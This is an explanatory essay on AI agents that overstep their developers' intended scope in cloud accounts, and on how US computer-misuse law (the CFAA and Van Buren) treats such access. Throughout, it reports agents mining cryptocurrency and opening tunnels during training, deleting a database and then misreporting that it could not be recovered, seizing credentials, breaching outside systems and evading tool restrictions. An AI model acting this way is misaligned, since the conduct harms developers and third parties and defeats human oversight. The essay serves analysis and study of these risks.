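# What "unauthorized" means when an AI agent misuses its own developer's cloud account

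## What happens when an agent misuses its developer's own cloud account?

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that chooses and carries out its own steps towards a goal someone gave it. It may run commands, edit files or send requests to other computers. Developers usually train and run agents on rented machines, through an account with a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services or Alibaba Cloud. Sometimes an agent uses that account in ways its developer never intended, such as mining cryptocurrency on the training machines or renting more machines than anyone wanted. The people who wrote the rules on computer misuse mostly had in mind an outsider who breaks into somebody else's system. Here, one company holds the account, runs the agent and suffers the loss. Most people would still call the agent's conduct "unauthorized", but that word can mean at least four things.

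### The ROME incident

A much-discussed example comes from the development of ROME, an open-source programming agent built on Alibaba's Qwen3 model. *Let It Flow* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes its training, which partly used reinforcement learning. In this method, the model attempts a task over many turns, a scoring step grades the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make higher-scoring behavior more likely. Each attempt runs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to keep mistakes from affecting anything outside it. The team's sandbox manager also limits each sandbox's network traffic.

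The team met urgently early one morning because Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall had flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some alerts were for attempts to probe or enter internal network resources. Others were for traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, which means running calculations to earn new coins from a currency's network. Mining mainly takes processor time and electricity, so a miner benefits from using rented processors that someone else pays for.

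The engineers first took this for an ordinary security incident, either a mistake in the rules for outgoing traffic or an outside intruder. But the alerts kept returning at irregular intervals over several training runs. The engineers then compared the firewall's timestamps with their own system records and training logs. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and executing code, and the model's logs showed that the agent had started the steps that led to it.

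In the team's view, the most striking episode was when the agent opened a tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. Such a tunnel lets the outside computer reach back in, and because the connection starts from the inside, a firewall that guards against incoming connections does little to stop it. The agent also mined on processors that the team had set aside for training. According to Wang and colleagues, this slowed training, raised costs and created "clear legal and reputational exposure". Neither the tunnel nor the mining was requested in the task prompts or required for the tasks.

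The matching timestamps and the model's logs are together fairly good evidence that the agent, not an intruder, issued the commands, but much weaker evidence of why it did so. Somebody could have planted instructions in material the agent read while working, which is a known kind of attack, and the team does not report checking for this. It is also slightly unclear which model acted. The incident is described in the paper's section on preparing training data, where the team ran several different models to produce examples, but the description attributes the conduct to reinforcement learning, which comes later in the paper. This matters legally because a model from another company would involve a further party, the model's supplier.

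*Let It Flow* offers only one phrase about the agent's motive, "instrumental side effects of autonomous tool use under RL optimization" (RL is reinforcement learning). The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026) interprets this to mean that the agent had apparently decided that more computing power and money would help it finish its tasks. That may be right, but the published account doesn't establish it.

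Wang and colleagues leave out facts that a lawyer would want. They do not say how long the episode lasted, what it cost, how much was mined or where the coins went. They also do not identify the owner of the outside address, and they report no legal consequences. Alibaba has not publicly supplied these details. It did not immediately respond to Axios for *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), and AsiaOne's *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of Chinese-powered agents, also records no reply from the company.

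Other writers have added details that are not in the team's own account of the incident. In *The ROME Incident*, a column for SC Media, Shira Shamban of the security firm CYE writes that the agent entered billing accounts and corporate digital wallets and authorized payments for better machines. Shamban values the diverted computing at tens of thousands of dollars and dates the alerts to 3–7 March 2026. Those dates cannot be right, because the paper first appeared in December 2025. *Alibaba's AI Agent Hijacked GPUs and Dug Reverse SSH Tunnels*, a blog post by the security vendor grith, repeats the billing claim. That claim deserves particular caution because spending a developer's money on new machines is legally different from misusing machines already running, and the original source supports only the second for ROME.

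Accounts of how the incident ended also differ. *Chinese-powered AI agents show the same deception as their US rivals* (Stan, 2026), a summary of the Reuters review, says the mining continued until security systems stopped it. *跟美國模型一起學壞？* (黃, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the same review, adds that there is no evidence that the agent gained a lasting presence on an outside computer. The team reported that a firewall flagged traffic and that violations recurred.

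ROME is also an awkward test for the law because the developer and the cloud provider were both part of Alibaba. The Block places the researchers within Alibaba's AI efforts, Axios calls them an Alibaba-affiliated team, and the machines and firewall belonged to Alibaba Cloud. If the two had been unrelated, the developer would have paid for hours of computing it did not get to use, while the provider would have earned its usual fee from a customer whose conduct may have broken its terms. Here, any payment went from one part of Alibaba to another, and neither part had much reason to sue the other. ROME is therefore a useful example of the conduct, but it gives little help in identifying who was wronged.

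### How a cloud account decides what a program may do

A cloud provider owns the buildings, the computers and the network between them. A customer opens an account, accepts the provider's terms and can then rent machines by the hour or even the second. Software handles the order, normally without anyone at the provider looking at it. The account holder, meaning the person or company that has this contract with the provider, controls what runs on the rented machines and receives the bill.

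Access inside the account depends on credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that prove to a computer system who is making a request. Each credential comes with rules about what its holder may do. For programs, developers usually write those rules into a role, a named set of permissions such as "read this storage area" or "start and stop machines of this type". When the developer attaches the role to a rented machine, programs running on that machine can get short-lived credentials for the role without anyone typing a password.

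Suppose an agent on such a machine requests another. The provider's software checks that the credential is genuine, looks up the role behind it and searches for a rule that permits this action on this resource. If it finds one and nothing else forbids the action, the machine starts. Otherwise, the request fails. The software doesn't check the reason for the request, so it treats a machine for mining the same as one for a software test, provided the role covers both.

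Much of what an agent does never goes through the cloud account's permission check. Once a machine is running, its operating system and any sandbox the developer has built control which programs use its processors, and the account's roles have little bearing on this. An agent can therefore mine cryptocurrency on a running machine without any new permission from the account. The mining software does have to communicate with outside servers, so network controls may detect it first, as the firewall did with ROME.

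A developer could give an agent a role that fits its task exactly, but roles tend to be broader. SC Media describes agents that inherit the broad permissions of the developer, or of the service account they run under, and users who do not know what their agents can do. This happens partly because people notice missing permissions within minutes, when the job fails, while excess permissions cause no trouble until something misuses them. Engineers also add permissions for one piece of work and forget to remove them.

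Agents make the problem worse. An engineer can list in advance the requests that a payroll program will make. Agents are useful partly because nobody has to spell out their steps beforehand, but this also means nobody can list their exact requests. Providers offer other safeguards, such as quotas on the number of machines an account may rent and alerts when spending passes a set sum. But a company that trains AI models will often have asked for a high quota, and an alert typically sends a message without stopping the machines.

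### Four senses of "unauthorized"

*Let It Flow* contains the phrase "unauthorized repurposing of provisioned GPU capacity" (GPUs are the processors used for training), which doesn't specify whose authorization was missing. The processors ran the mining software, so in one sense the system allowed it, but the team plainly had not meant it to happen. Whether the cloud contract forbade it and whether criminal law did are separate questions. It helps to distinguish four terms.

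- *Technical permission* is what the account's access rules let a given credential do. Inside a rented machine, the equivalent is what the operating system and the sandbox let a program do.
- *Intended scope* is what the developer meant the agent to do, whether or not any rule enforces it.
- *Contract permission* is what the cloud provider's terms allow the account holder to do.
- *Legal authorization* is what a computer misuse statute counts as permission. In the United States the main such statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, or CFAA.

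An act can pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose a developer tells an agent to mine cryptocurrency on a cloud whose terms forbid mining. The agent has technical permission because its role allows the work, and mining is within the intended scope because the developer asked for it, but the contract prohibits it. Or suppose an engineer mistypes an access rule, so an agent can't open the dataset it is supposed to analyse. Reading the data is within the intended scope and the contract doesn't forbid it, but the agent lacks technical permission. If the agent then reaches the data another way, it does what its developer wanted but gets around the developer's own rules.

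The most important case here is access that is technically permitted but outside the intended scope, which can be called nominally authorized access. The developer gave the agent a working key, and the agent used it for something other than its intended purpose.

Technical permission is comparatively easy to establish afterwards, because access rules and logs record it. Intended scope is harder to establish, because developers seldom write down everything an agent should leave alone. Instructions for a programming exercise, for example, would not normally mention cryptocurrency mining. Wang and colleagues in effect applied a two-part test, which was that the prompts had not requested the conduct and the tasks did not require it. The first part is weak evidence on its own, since a programming agent constantly does things that no prompt mentions, such as installing a software library. The result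 therefore depends mostly on the second part. Mining was clearly not required, but the answer would be less clear for an agent that rents a second machine because the first is slow.

Legal authorization is the least settled of the four because it may depend on the others. The same act may be lawful or criminal according to whether a court looks to the access rules, the terms of a contract or what the system's owner wanted.

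### Four cases

The next four cases share one set-up and, unlike ROME, involve separate companies. A developer rents eight machines, each with eight processors suited to AI training, from a provider it has no other connection with, and is training a programming agent on them. The agent's role lets it run programs on those machines, read one storage area and rent an occasional extra machine to test its code. Nobody has instructed it to do any of the things described below, and no outsider has tampered with it.

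In case A, the agent mines cryptocurrency on the eight machines it already has. The developer's bill doesn't rise, because it pays for the machines whether they train or mine, but it loses training time. If the machines cost $50 an hour each and mining takes up a quarter of their capacity for 62 hours, then $6,200 of the $24,800 the developer pays for that period goes to mining instead of training. This case is closest to what the ROME team reported.

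In case B the agent rents more machines than anyone wanted. It starts 40 of them at six on a Friday evening, and an engineer shuts them down at eight on Monday morning, 62 hours later. The bill is the number of machines times the hours times the price per hour:

40 machines × 62 hours × $50 = $124,000

The $50 hourly rate is an assumed round number, not any provider's list price. Prices vary by provider, region and processor type, and change often. At $30 an hour the same weekend of use would cost $74,400, and at $80 it would cost $198,400. The provider has supplied exactly what the agent ordered with a valid credential.

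In case C, the agent's role does not cover a storage area that holds customer records, and its request to open that area fails. The agent finds an administrator's key that somebody left by mistake in a configuration file it is allowed to read, and it uses the key to open the records. Everything happens within the developer's account.

In case D, the agent uses one of the eight machines to get past the access controls of a server outside the developer's account. The server belongs to another company, which has no contract with the developer and never agreed to the access.

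| Case | Technical permission | Intended scope | Who suffers first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: mining on allotted machines | Yes, since the agent may run programs there | Outside | The developer, in lost training time |
| B: renting 40 extra machines | Yes, since the role covers renting | Renting a test machine is inside, renting 40 is outside | The developer, through the bill |
| C: using a found administrator key | No for the agent's own credential, yes for the key | Outside | The developer and the customers in the records |
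| D: entering another company's server | The other company's rules decide, and they refuse | Outside | The other company |

Cases A and B are both nominally authorized access, though Case B depends on the number of machines, and it is hard to say at which one the agent exceeded its intended scope. Case C is the hardest to classify. Access rules apply to a credential regardless of who holds it, so the provider's software accepts a genuine administrator's key from the agent. Whether the agent had permission then depends on whether permission is judged by the key or by the agent using it.

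ROME's other conduct falls somewhere around C and D. Its probing of internal networks would belong with C if those networks were the team's own, and with D if they belonged to other parts of Alibaba or to its customers, but the published description doesn't make clear whose they were. The tunnel reached outside the account, but nobody has shown that it broke into anything at the other end. In a clearer example of D, OpenAI agents hacked the open-source platform Hugging Face, as AsiaOne reports. In another, Tencent test agents made more than 2,600 attempts in 11 days to get past the defenses of Alibaba's map service, according to Amir (2026) in *'Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior'*.

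## How often do agents go beyond what they were meant to do?

There is no public count of how often AI agents overstep. The evidence comes from incidents, most of them disclosed by the companies that ran the agents, and from a few tests that measured a rate. The facts about each incident that matter most for the law are who owned the system the agent reached and whether the credential it used technically permitted what it did.

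### Inside the account

In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, whose customers build software by describing what they want, deleted a customer's production (live) database. The customer, Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded the software community SaaStr, had told the agent to change nothing further without approval. The database held records on more than a thousand executives and about as many companies. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered. After Lemkin described the loss on social media, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied that the deletion was unacceptable and that Replit would separate development databases from production ones.

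The agent's credential covered the live database, so its access was nominally authorized. Only an instruction in ordinary language prohibited the deletion. In the Replit case, unlike ROME, a customer lost the data rather than the company that made the agent, and the customer had good reason to complain in public.

OpenAI gives a fuller account of misuse inside a developer's own systems in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had given many of its agents one shared credential for an internal service that supplies software packages. On May 12, 2026, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it could not reach, so it used the service to leave a note asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began leaving their own, and the service gradually turned into a message board. The agents could build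 it without breaking anything because the credential let them write files, though OpenAI had issued it for fetching packages.

Agents later went further. From June 26, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had administrator access to the same service. Nobody had given them this access, and their heavy use brought the service down on July 4. On July 19, agents obtained credentials for parts of OpenAI's cloud environment and used them to create load balancers, which pass incoming internet traffic on to other machines. The load balancers potentially exposed a limited part of OpenAI's internal infrastructure to the internet. This incident combines features of cases B and C, since the agents used credentials they hadn't been issued to create cloud resources that nobody wanted.

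OpenAI noticed much of this early but was slow to understand it. An internal team observed the message board around May 26. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and staff traced the activity to an evaluation, but the on-call responders advised that the run did not need to be stopped. After the outage, OpenAI took the service offline and blocked some of the agents' routes. It resumed cybersecurity evaluations on July 7, and agents had a new message board the next day. OpenAI shut the evaluation down only in response to the July 19 alert, almost ten weeks after the first notes.

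Milder examples occur in ordinary office work. Claude Opus 4.6 sent emails without human permission, according to NDTV's summary of a risk report Anthropic published in February 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, describes a scan of the company's recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. The scan found that models had made use of various mistakes in how staff set up sandboxes, but none of this compromised a system outside the sandbox.

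### Other people's systems

The agents that entered Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the test without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, to measure the most its models could do. It had not given the agents direct internet access, but they obtained it and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution". An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, was responsible for most of the activity.

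Some of the credentials the agents used were genuine. Hugging Face users had left them exposed on the internet, but neither Hugging Face nor those users had agreed to the access. The agents then reached areas that ordinary users' credentials don't give access to. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of the platform's data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used four accounts on four other services, and used two of those accounts only to read data.

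The intrusion lasted from July 11 to July 13. Hugging Face detected it, told law enforcement, and announced it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Its staff later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On July 17, OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the break-in had affected its data. On July 20, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials, and that match helped connect the two investigations. OpenAI thus learned that its own agents were responsible nine days after the intrusion began, with help from Hugging Face's records.

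OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude entered the real systems of three outside organizations. Each task was a capture-the-flag challenge, an exercise in which the player must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic had told Claude that everything was a simulation with no internet connection, but the connection was live because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the exercises. The instructions also set no limits on where Claude could look for the data.

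In the most serious incident, Claude gained access to several hundred rows of an organization's production data. In another, Claude published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic identified all three by July 24 and notified the organizations on July 27. The two organizations it reached had not noticed anything.

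In a September follow-up assessment, Anthropic reports a fourth incident, from January 2026, which it found in August among transcripts that the first search had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it had called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because Claude had false information about its surroundings. By September it had concluded that Claude's reasoning tended to favor conclusions that let it continue the task. One model, Opus 4.7, recognized that its target was a real company and assumed that the exercise included it. When Anthropic reran parts of that episode with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Claude Mythos 5, which had published the package, changed its behavior only when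 the evidence of a real internet connection was unambiguous. A third model stopped on its own once it realized that its target was real, but in most reruns it kept going. These differences suggest that stating the intended scope more clearly would prevent some overstepping, but not all.

All of those agents were following instructions to attack something. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes less dramatic cases that are arguably more informative about everyday use. They arose in tasks such as web searches, scientific analysis, form filling and data collection, according to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean-language summary. Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that its owners offered only for a fee or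 to token holders, and got around limits in its web-fetching tool. The first three involved outside systems, including some run by US government agencies. The fourth involved Anthropic's own tool, so Claude evaded its developer's restriction. Anthropic does not name the organizations and describes the real-world impact as minimal.

One of the owners, Anthropic, has come forward. On July 18 its model Claude Haiku 4.5, which was assigned to make up and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, sent an invented tip about an unsolved homicide through a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The site marked the tip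 as spam. In Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police said they learned of it only when Anthropic told them, in the week of the company's report. They criticized a delay of two months, but these dates imply a delay of more than eleven weeks.

The tip does not fit case D. Anyone may fill in a public form, so the agent had technical permission on a system that belonged to someone else. It is also less clear than with mining that the agent went outside its intended scope, because its instructions listed what was forbidden and sending a tip was not on the list.

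| Incident | Owner of the system | Technical permission | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent, July 2025 | Replit's customer | Yes | The customer, soon afterwards |
| OpenAI's message board, May 2026 | OpenAI | Yes | An OpenAI team, after about two weeks |
| Load balancers in OpenAI's cloud, July 2026 | OpenAI | No for the credentials OpenAI issued, yes for those the agents obtained | OpenAI's monitoring, the same day |
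| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face | No, though some of the keys were genuine | Hugging Face within five days, OpenAI after nine |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations, from January 2026 | Outside organizations | No | Anthropic, after as long as seven months |
| Philadelphia police tip, July 2026 | The police website's operator | Yes, since anyone may use the form | Anthropic, which told the police after more than eleven weeks |

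Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to what it calls persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot finish a task as given. OpenAI saw much the same behavior on May 8, when an agent that had to complete a spreadsheet from linked files it could not open tried to get past the block on internet access. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible.

### Measured rates

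One of the few clear counts comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag challenge on a simulated network and ran it 43 times. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was its practice then, and the model's cyber safeguards were off. In nine runs (about 21%), the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). With so few runs, the result is compatible with a true rate of roughly 11% to 35%.

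Anthropic's July review found a much lower rate for the same kind of exercise, six runs in 141,006, or about 0.004%. Several things probably contribute to the gap. Many of Anthropic's runs may never have had a working connection, whereas all of the institute's did. The review covered a range of models and counted only break-ins, while the institute counted any unsanctioned action that affected outsiders. The review's search also missed at least one incident. Readers can therefore learn little from the 0.004% about what a model does once it has the opportunity, or from the institute's 21% about how often that opportunity comes up.

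Anthropic also built a simulated challenge that an agent could solve only by going outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. In every such case, the newer models had first correctly stated that they were in a simulation, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the figures to real systems.

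To get from such a test to a rate for ordinary work, one would need a second number:

rate of overstepping = share of tasks the agent cannot finish within its scope × share of those in which it oversteps

If one task in 1,000 is impossible to complete within its scope, and the agent oversteps in 30% of those, then it oversteps in three tasks out of 10,000. The one-in-1,000 figure is invented, and no developer has published a real one. The real figure would vary a great deal between companies because it depends on how carefully people write tasks and access rules.

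Monitoring figures come closer to everyday work. A system card is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model, and *Reckless Agentic Behavior* is a set of notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, Anthropic's automated monitors found the model getting around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A completion is a single response, and an agent may produce hundreds of them in one task. If each of 200 completions carried an independent 0.01% chance, the chance of at least one such act in the task would be

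1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰ ≈ 2%

This is an upper estimate, because 0.01% is a maximum and incidents tend to cluster in a few difficult tasks. The monitors can also miss incidents. When Anthropic tried new monitors on the transcript of the malicious package, those that read the model's reasoning after the event didn't flag it, because they classified everything in the transcript as unreal based on that reasoning.

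The same notes give rates for destructive actions in programming work, which is closer to what happened at Replit. Mythos Preview acted destructively in 18–25% of trials and the older Opus 4.6 in 40–48%. But the testers had written the beginning of the model's response in those trials, so the rates are much better evidence of how readily a model continues bad behavior than of how often it starts it.

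### Why misuse inside an account seldom becomes public

Hugging Face is the only outside organization in these incidents known to have caught an agent itself. The two companies that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything, and neither had the Philadelphia police. The public knows about most of the incidents because a developer searched its own records and chose to publish what it found. Disclosures became more frequent after July 2026. OpenAI released six reports of unexpected or unauthorized behavior on September 16, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. The October cases came from a review Anthropic began in July, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*. Some of the increase must therefore come from companies looking harder, so it doesn't show that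 agents are misbehaving more often.

Misuse inside a developer's own account is the least likely kind to become public. Often only the developer can see it and only the developer is harmed, and publishing it would be embarrassing and bring little benefit. The July 4 outage harmed only OpenAI, which described it in a report prompted by what had happened to Hugging Face. Replit's deletion became known through an angry customer. A developer whose agent rents a few unneeded machines might well blame the bill on a programming error, delete the machines and never investigate what the agent was doing.

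Even a very large search can miss such conduct. The first stage of Anthropic's search through its 481 million transcripts looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. That is a sensible way to find agents that have escaped, but an agent can waste training time on its own machines, or open a storage area its developer never meant it to read, without leaving such signs. The scarcity of published examples of cases A to C is therefore weak evidence that they are rare.

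## Does US hacking law cover misuse of access that was granted?

Someone who uses a working password for a forbidden purpose generally does not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The Supreme Court decided this in 2021, in a case about a police sergeant who sold a database search. The Court did not decide whether a written rule can make part of a computer off limits when the person's password still opens it. The leading cases concern employees, contractors and rival companies, so applying them to an AI agent inside its own developer's account involves some guesswork.

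### What the access offence requires

The most relevant part of the CFAA, § 1030(a)(2), makes it an offence to get information from a "protected computer" by intentionally accessing a computer either "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". A first offence usually carries up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the motive was commercial advantage or private gain. Victims can also sue in some circumstances. Courts interpret these terms the same way in civil and criminal cases, so a ruling in a company's lawsuit against former staff also affects what prosecutors can charge.

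The legal definition of "protected computer" covers all computers used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, including some outside the United States, regardless of how secure they are. In practice, that means at least every computer that connects to the internet, so rented cloud machines qualify.

The requirement to obtain information fits cases A and B poorly. When an agent mines cryptocurrency on its existing machines, or rents 40 more that nobody wanted, the developer loses processor time or money. A prosecutor could probably point to some information the agent obtained, since mining software exchanges data with outside servers and an order for a new machine returns some details about it, but that would be an odd way to describe what went wrong. Case C easily meets the requirement because the agent opens customer records.

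If we set aside whether software can "access" a computer at all and whose intent counts, the remaining element is authorization. The CFAA does not define "without authorization", but it defines "exceeds authorized access" as accessing a computer with authorization and using that access to obtain or alter information "that the accesser is not entitled so to obtain or alter".

### *Van Buren* and the gates

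The defendant in the Supreme Court case *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) was Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia. At the FBI's direction, an acquaintance offered him about $5,000 to look up a license plate in the state's law enforcement database. Van Buren ran the search from a patrol car with valid credentials, though he had learned in training that the department prohibited personal use of the database. A jury convicted him under the CFAA, and the trial court sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

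Both sides agreed that Van Buren was authorized to use the database and entitled to look up license plates in it. They disagreed about the word "so" in the definition. The government thought it referred to any limit on the circumstances in which a person may obtain information, including a limit in a workplace policy. Van Buren thought it referred only to the method just mentioned in the definition, using a computer one is authorized to access. The Court illustrated Van Buren's reading with an employee who has access to Folder Y but not Folder X. The employee violates the CFAA by taking information from Folder X, but not by taking it from Folder Y, whatever the purpose.

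The Court adopted this reading by six votes to three, ending a long disagreement among the federal appeals courts (Congressional Research Service, 2021). It described the test as "gates-up-or-down": a person either can or cannot enter a computer, and either can or cannot enter a particular area within it. "Without authorization" concerns entry to the computer, and "exceeds authorized access" concerns entry to areas within it. The person's reason for entering doesn't matter in either case.

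The first federal computer crime law, from 1984, covered people who had authorization but used it "for purposes to which such authorization does not extend". This closely describes nominally authorized access, where an AI agent has technical permission but acts outside its intended scope. Congress later removed the reference to purpose, and the Court presumed that it had meant to change the law. The Court also pointed out that if every breach of a computer-use policy were a crime, an employee who read the news on a work computer would be a criminal.

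Justice Clarence Thomas's dissent was closer to everyday speech. He argued that people are "entitled" to do something only when they have proper grounds for it, and most people would probably say that Van Buren exceeded his authorized access. The majority conceded that this might be a good point if the phrase stood alone, but held that the CFAA's definition overrode the ordinary meaning. This difference explains why an engineer can reasonably call an agent's mining "unauthorized" when the CFAA does not cover it.

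### Can a written rule be a gate?

The Court declined to decide, in footnote 8, whether the gates are only technical or also include "limits contained in contracts or policies". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that this "brings policy gates back into play". Orin Kerr, a law professor whose work the Court cited five times, had urged it to adopt a technical test, according to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*. Zhao (2023), in *Gates of Computer Trespass*, objects that the Court never defined its gates, and proposes counting both barriers in code and checks on who the user is.

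Breaking a rule about purpose, such as "use these machines only for training", does not make access unauthorized. Van Buren broke his department's written policy on what he could use the database for, and the Court held that this did not violate the statute. The footnote leaves open only whether access is unauthorized when a written rule puts a whole area off limits, such as "never open the customer records", but the person's credential would still open it.

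Courts have since suggested different answers. In *Vox Marketing Group v. Prodigy Promos* (2021), a federal trial court in Utah wrote that hacking a password is not the only way to obtain access "without authorization". NRA Group, a debt collector, cited this in its *Application for Recall and Stay of the Mandate* (2025) because it had just lost the most important appeal on the subject.

That appeal, *NRA Group, LLC v. Nicole Durenleau*, went to the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and some neighboring areas. It arose from a missing password. One day in January 2021, Durenleau, a compliance manager, was at home with COVID when her employer, NRA Group, had to renew a state license by the end of the day. She gave her login to a colleague, Jamie Badaczewski, who signed in as Durenleau and found the missing password in a spreadsheet. The next day, Badaczewski emailed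 the whole spreadsheet to Durenleau's personal account. Company policies prohibited sharing passwords, impersonating another user and storing passwords in readable form. After both women had left, the company sued them under the CFAA.

The court ruled for the women in 2025. It held that, without "evidence of code-based hacking", employees with legitimate access do not violate the CFAA by breaking workplace computer policies, as Sidley's *Van Buren in Action* (2025) reports. In an amended opinion that October, the court compared the policies to road signs telling the women to turn around, but said the gates were still up. NRA Group complained that this answered the question in footnote 8 against employers. On March 30, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to *High Court Denies Debt Firm's Petition In CFAA Suit Against Ex-Workers* (Mealey's, 2026). The ruling therefore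 remains in force in the Third Circuit's region but is not national law.

The same court, the Third Circuit, was more cautious in *United States v. Frances Eddings* (December 2025). Jude Denis resigned from a charity after a week but still had a working link to a board member's email. A month later, Denis began downloading documents through it, and a friend, Frances Eddings, then demanded money from the charity. The court threw out Eddings' conviction because the charity had done nothing to withdraw its permission before Denis used the link. But it expressly left open whether a contract could make permission end automatically on resignation, and it cited footnote 8.

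The court also rejected Eddings' argument that an employer can withdraw permission only by locking the person out. It held that technical access is neither necessary nor sufficient for authorization, and that an email might be enough to end authorization. The court discussed an earlier case in which a contractor who worked on Toyota's computer systems was fired by his manager, by telephone one evening and then by a confirming email around midnight. Toyota did not disable his account until the next business day, and he attacked its systems in the meantime. The Sixth Circuit, another appeals court, held that he had no authorization, even though his password still worked.

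These decisions can be reconciled. An owner can end a user's permission entirely by saying so, but it can't use a policy to turn a current user's misuse of that permission into hacking, at least in the Third Circuit. For an AI agent, this means that "do not mine cryptocurrency" in a prompt probably has no effect under the CFAA, while "your access to this account has ended" might have one. An instruction never to open a particular storage area falls between these two. *Durenleau* suggests that it would also have no effect under the CFAA, but the Supreme Court has not said so.

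### The theory that betrayal ends permission

Before *Van Buren*, some courts used a theory that would have fit the case of a disloyal AI agent much better. In *International Airport Centers v. Citrin* (2006), real estate companies had lent an employee, Jacob Citrin, a laptop. According to their complaint, Citrin decided to go into business for himself and erased the laptop's files, including evidence of his own misconduct, before returning it. The Seventh Circuit held that an employee who betrays an employer in this way ends the relationship that gave him authority to use its computer. Under this theory, the employee loses authorization at the moment of betrayal, even if the employer doesn't know about it.

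Under *Citrin*, ROME, the programming agent that mined cryptocurrency on Alibaba's training machines, would have lost its authorization when it turned from its tasks to mining, without anyone having to change an access rule or send a warning. This matters because developers tend to learn about misuse afterwards, when it is too late to withdraw permission.

The Ninth Circuit rejected the theory in *LVRC Holdings v. Brekka* (2009). Christopher Brekka had emailed company documents to himself while he still worked there. The court held that his authorization depended on the employer's actions, not his loyalty. The employer had given him permission to use the computer and had not yet revoked it. The court also thought an employee would have no fair warning that a private breach of duty could turn ordinary computer use into a federal crime.

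In *United States v. Nosal* (2012), a larger panel of the Ninth Circuit rejected the other argument for treating misuse of granted access as hacking. David Nosal had left the recruitment firm Korn/Ferry and persuaded former colleagues to download client information from its database. The colleagues had access to the database, but company policy forbade them to disclose its contents. The court held that "exceeds authorized access" covers breaches of limits on access but not breaches of limits on use. The Supreme Court took much the same view nine years later.

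*Van Buren* interpreted "exceeds authorized access", while *Citrin* relied on "without authorization". But the Supreme Court applied the gate test to both phrases, and under that test a change of loyalty doesn't end authorization. *Eddings* is a further obstacle to *Citrin*'s reasoning, because it holds that permission ends only when the owner takes some action to end it, or perhaps when an existing contract provides for it to end.

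It would be hard to revive *Citrin* for software alone, because the same words in the CFAA would then have to apply to disloyal employees as well. One could argue for reviving it on the ground that a program, unlike a person, needs no fair warning. But *Citrin* also depended on the duty of loyalty that an agent owes under agency law, where an "agent" is a person who has agreed to act for someone else. An AI agent is not an agent in that sense.

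### Whose permission counts on a rented machine?

In the employment cases, the employer owned or plainly controlled the computer. A cloud machine belongs to the provider, but the account holder decides who may use it. Security Boulevard's *The Return of the Laptop From Hell* (2024) raises the question of whether someone who hacks files on a cloud service has accessed the customer's computer or Amazon's.

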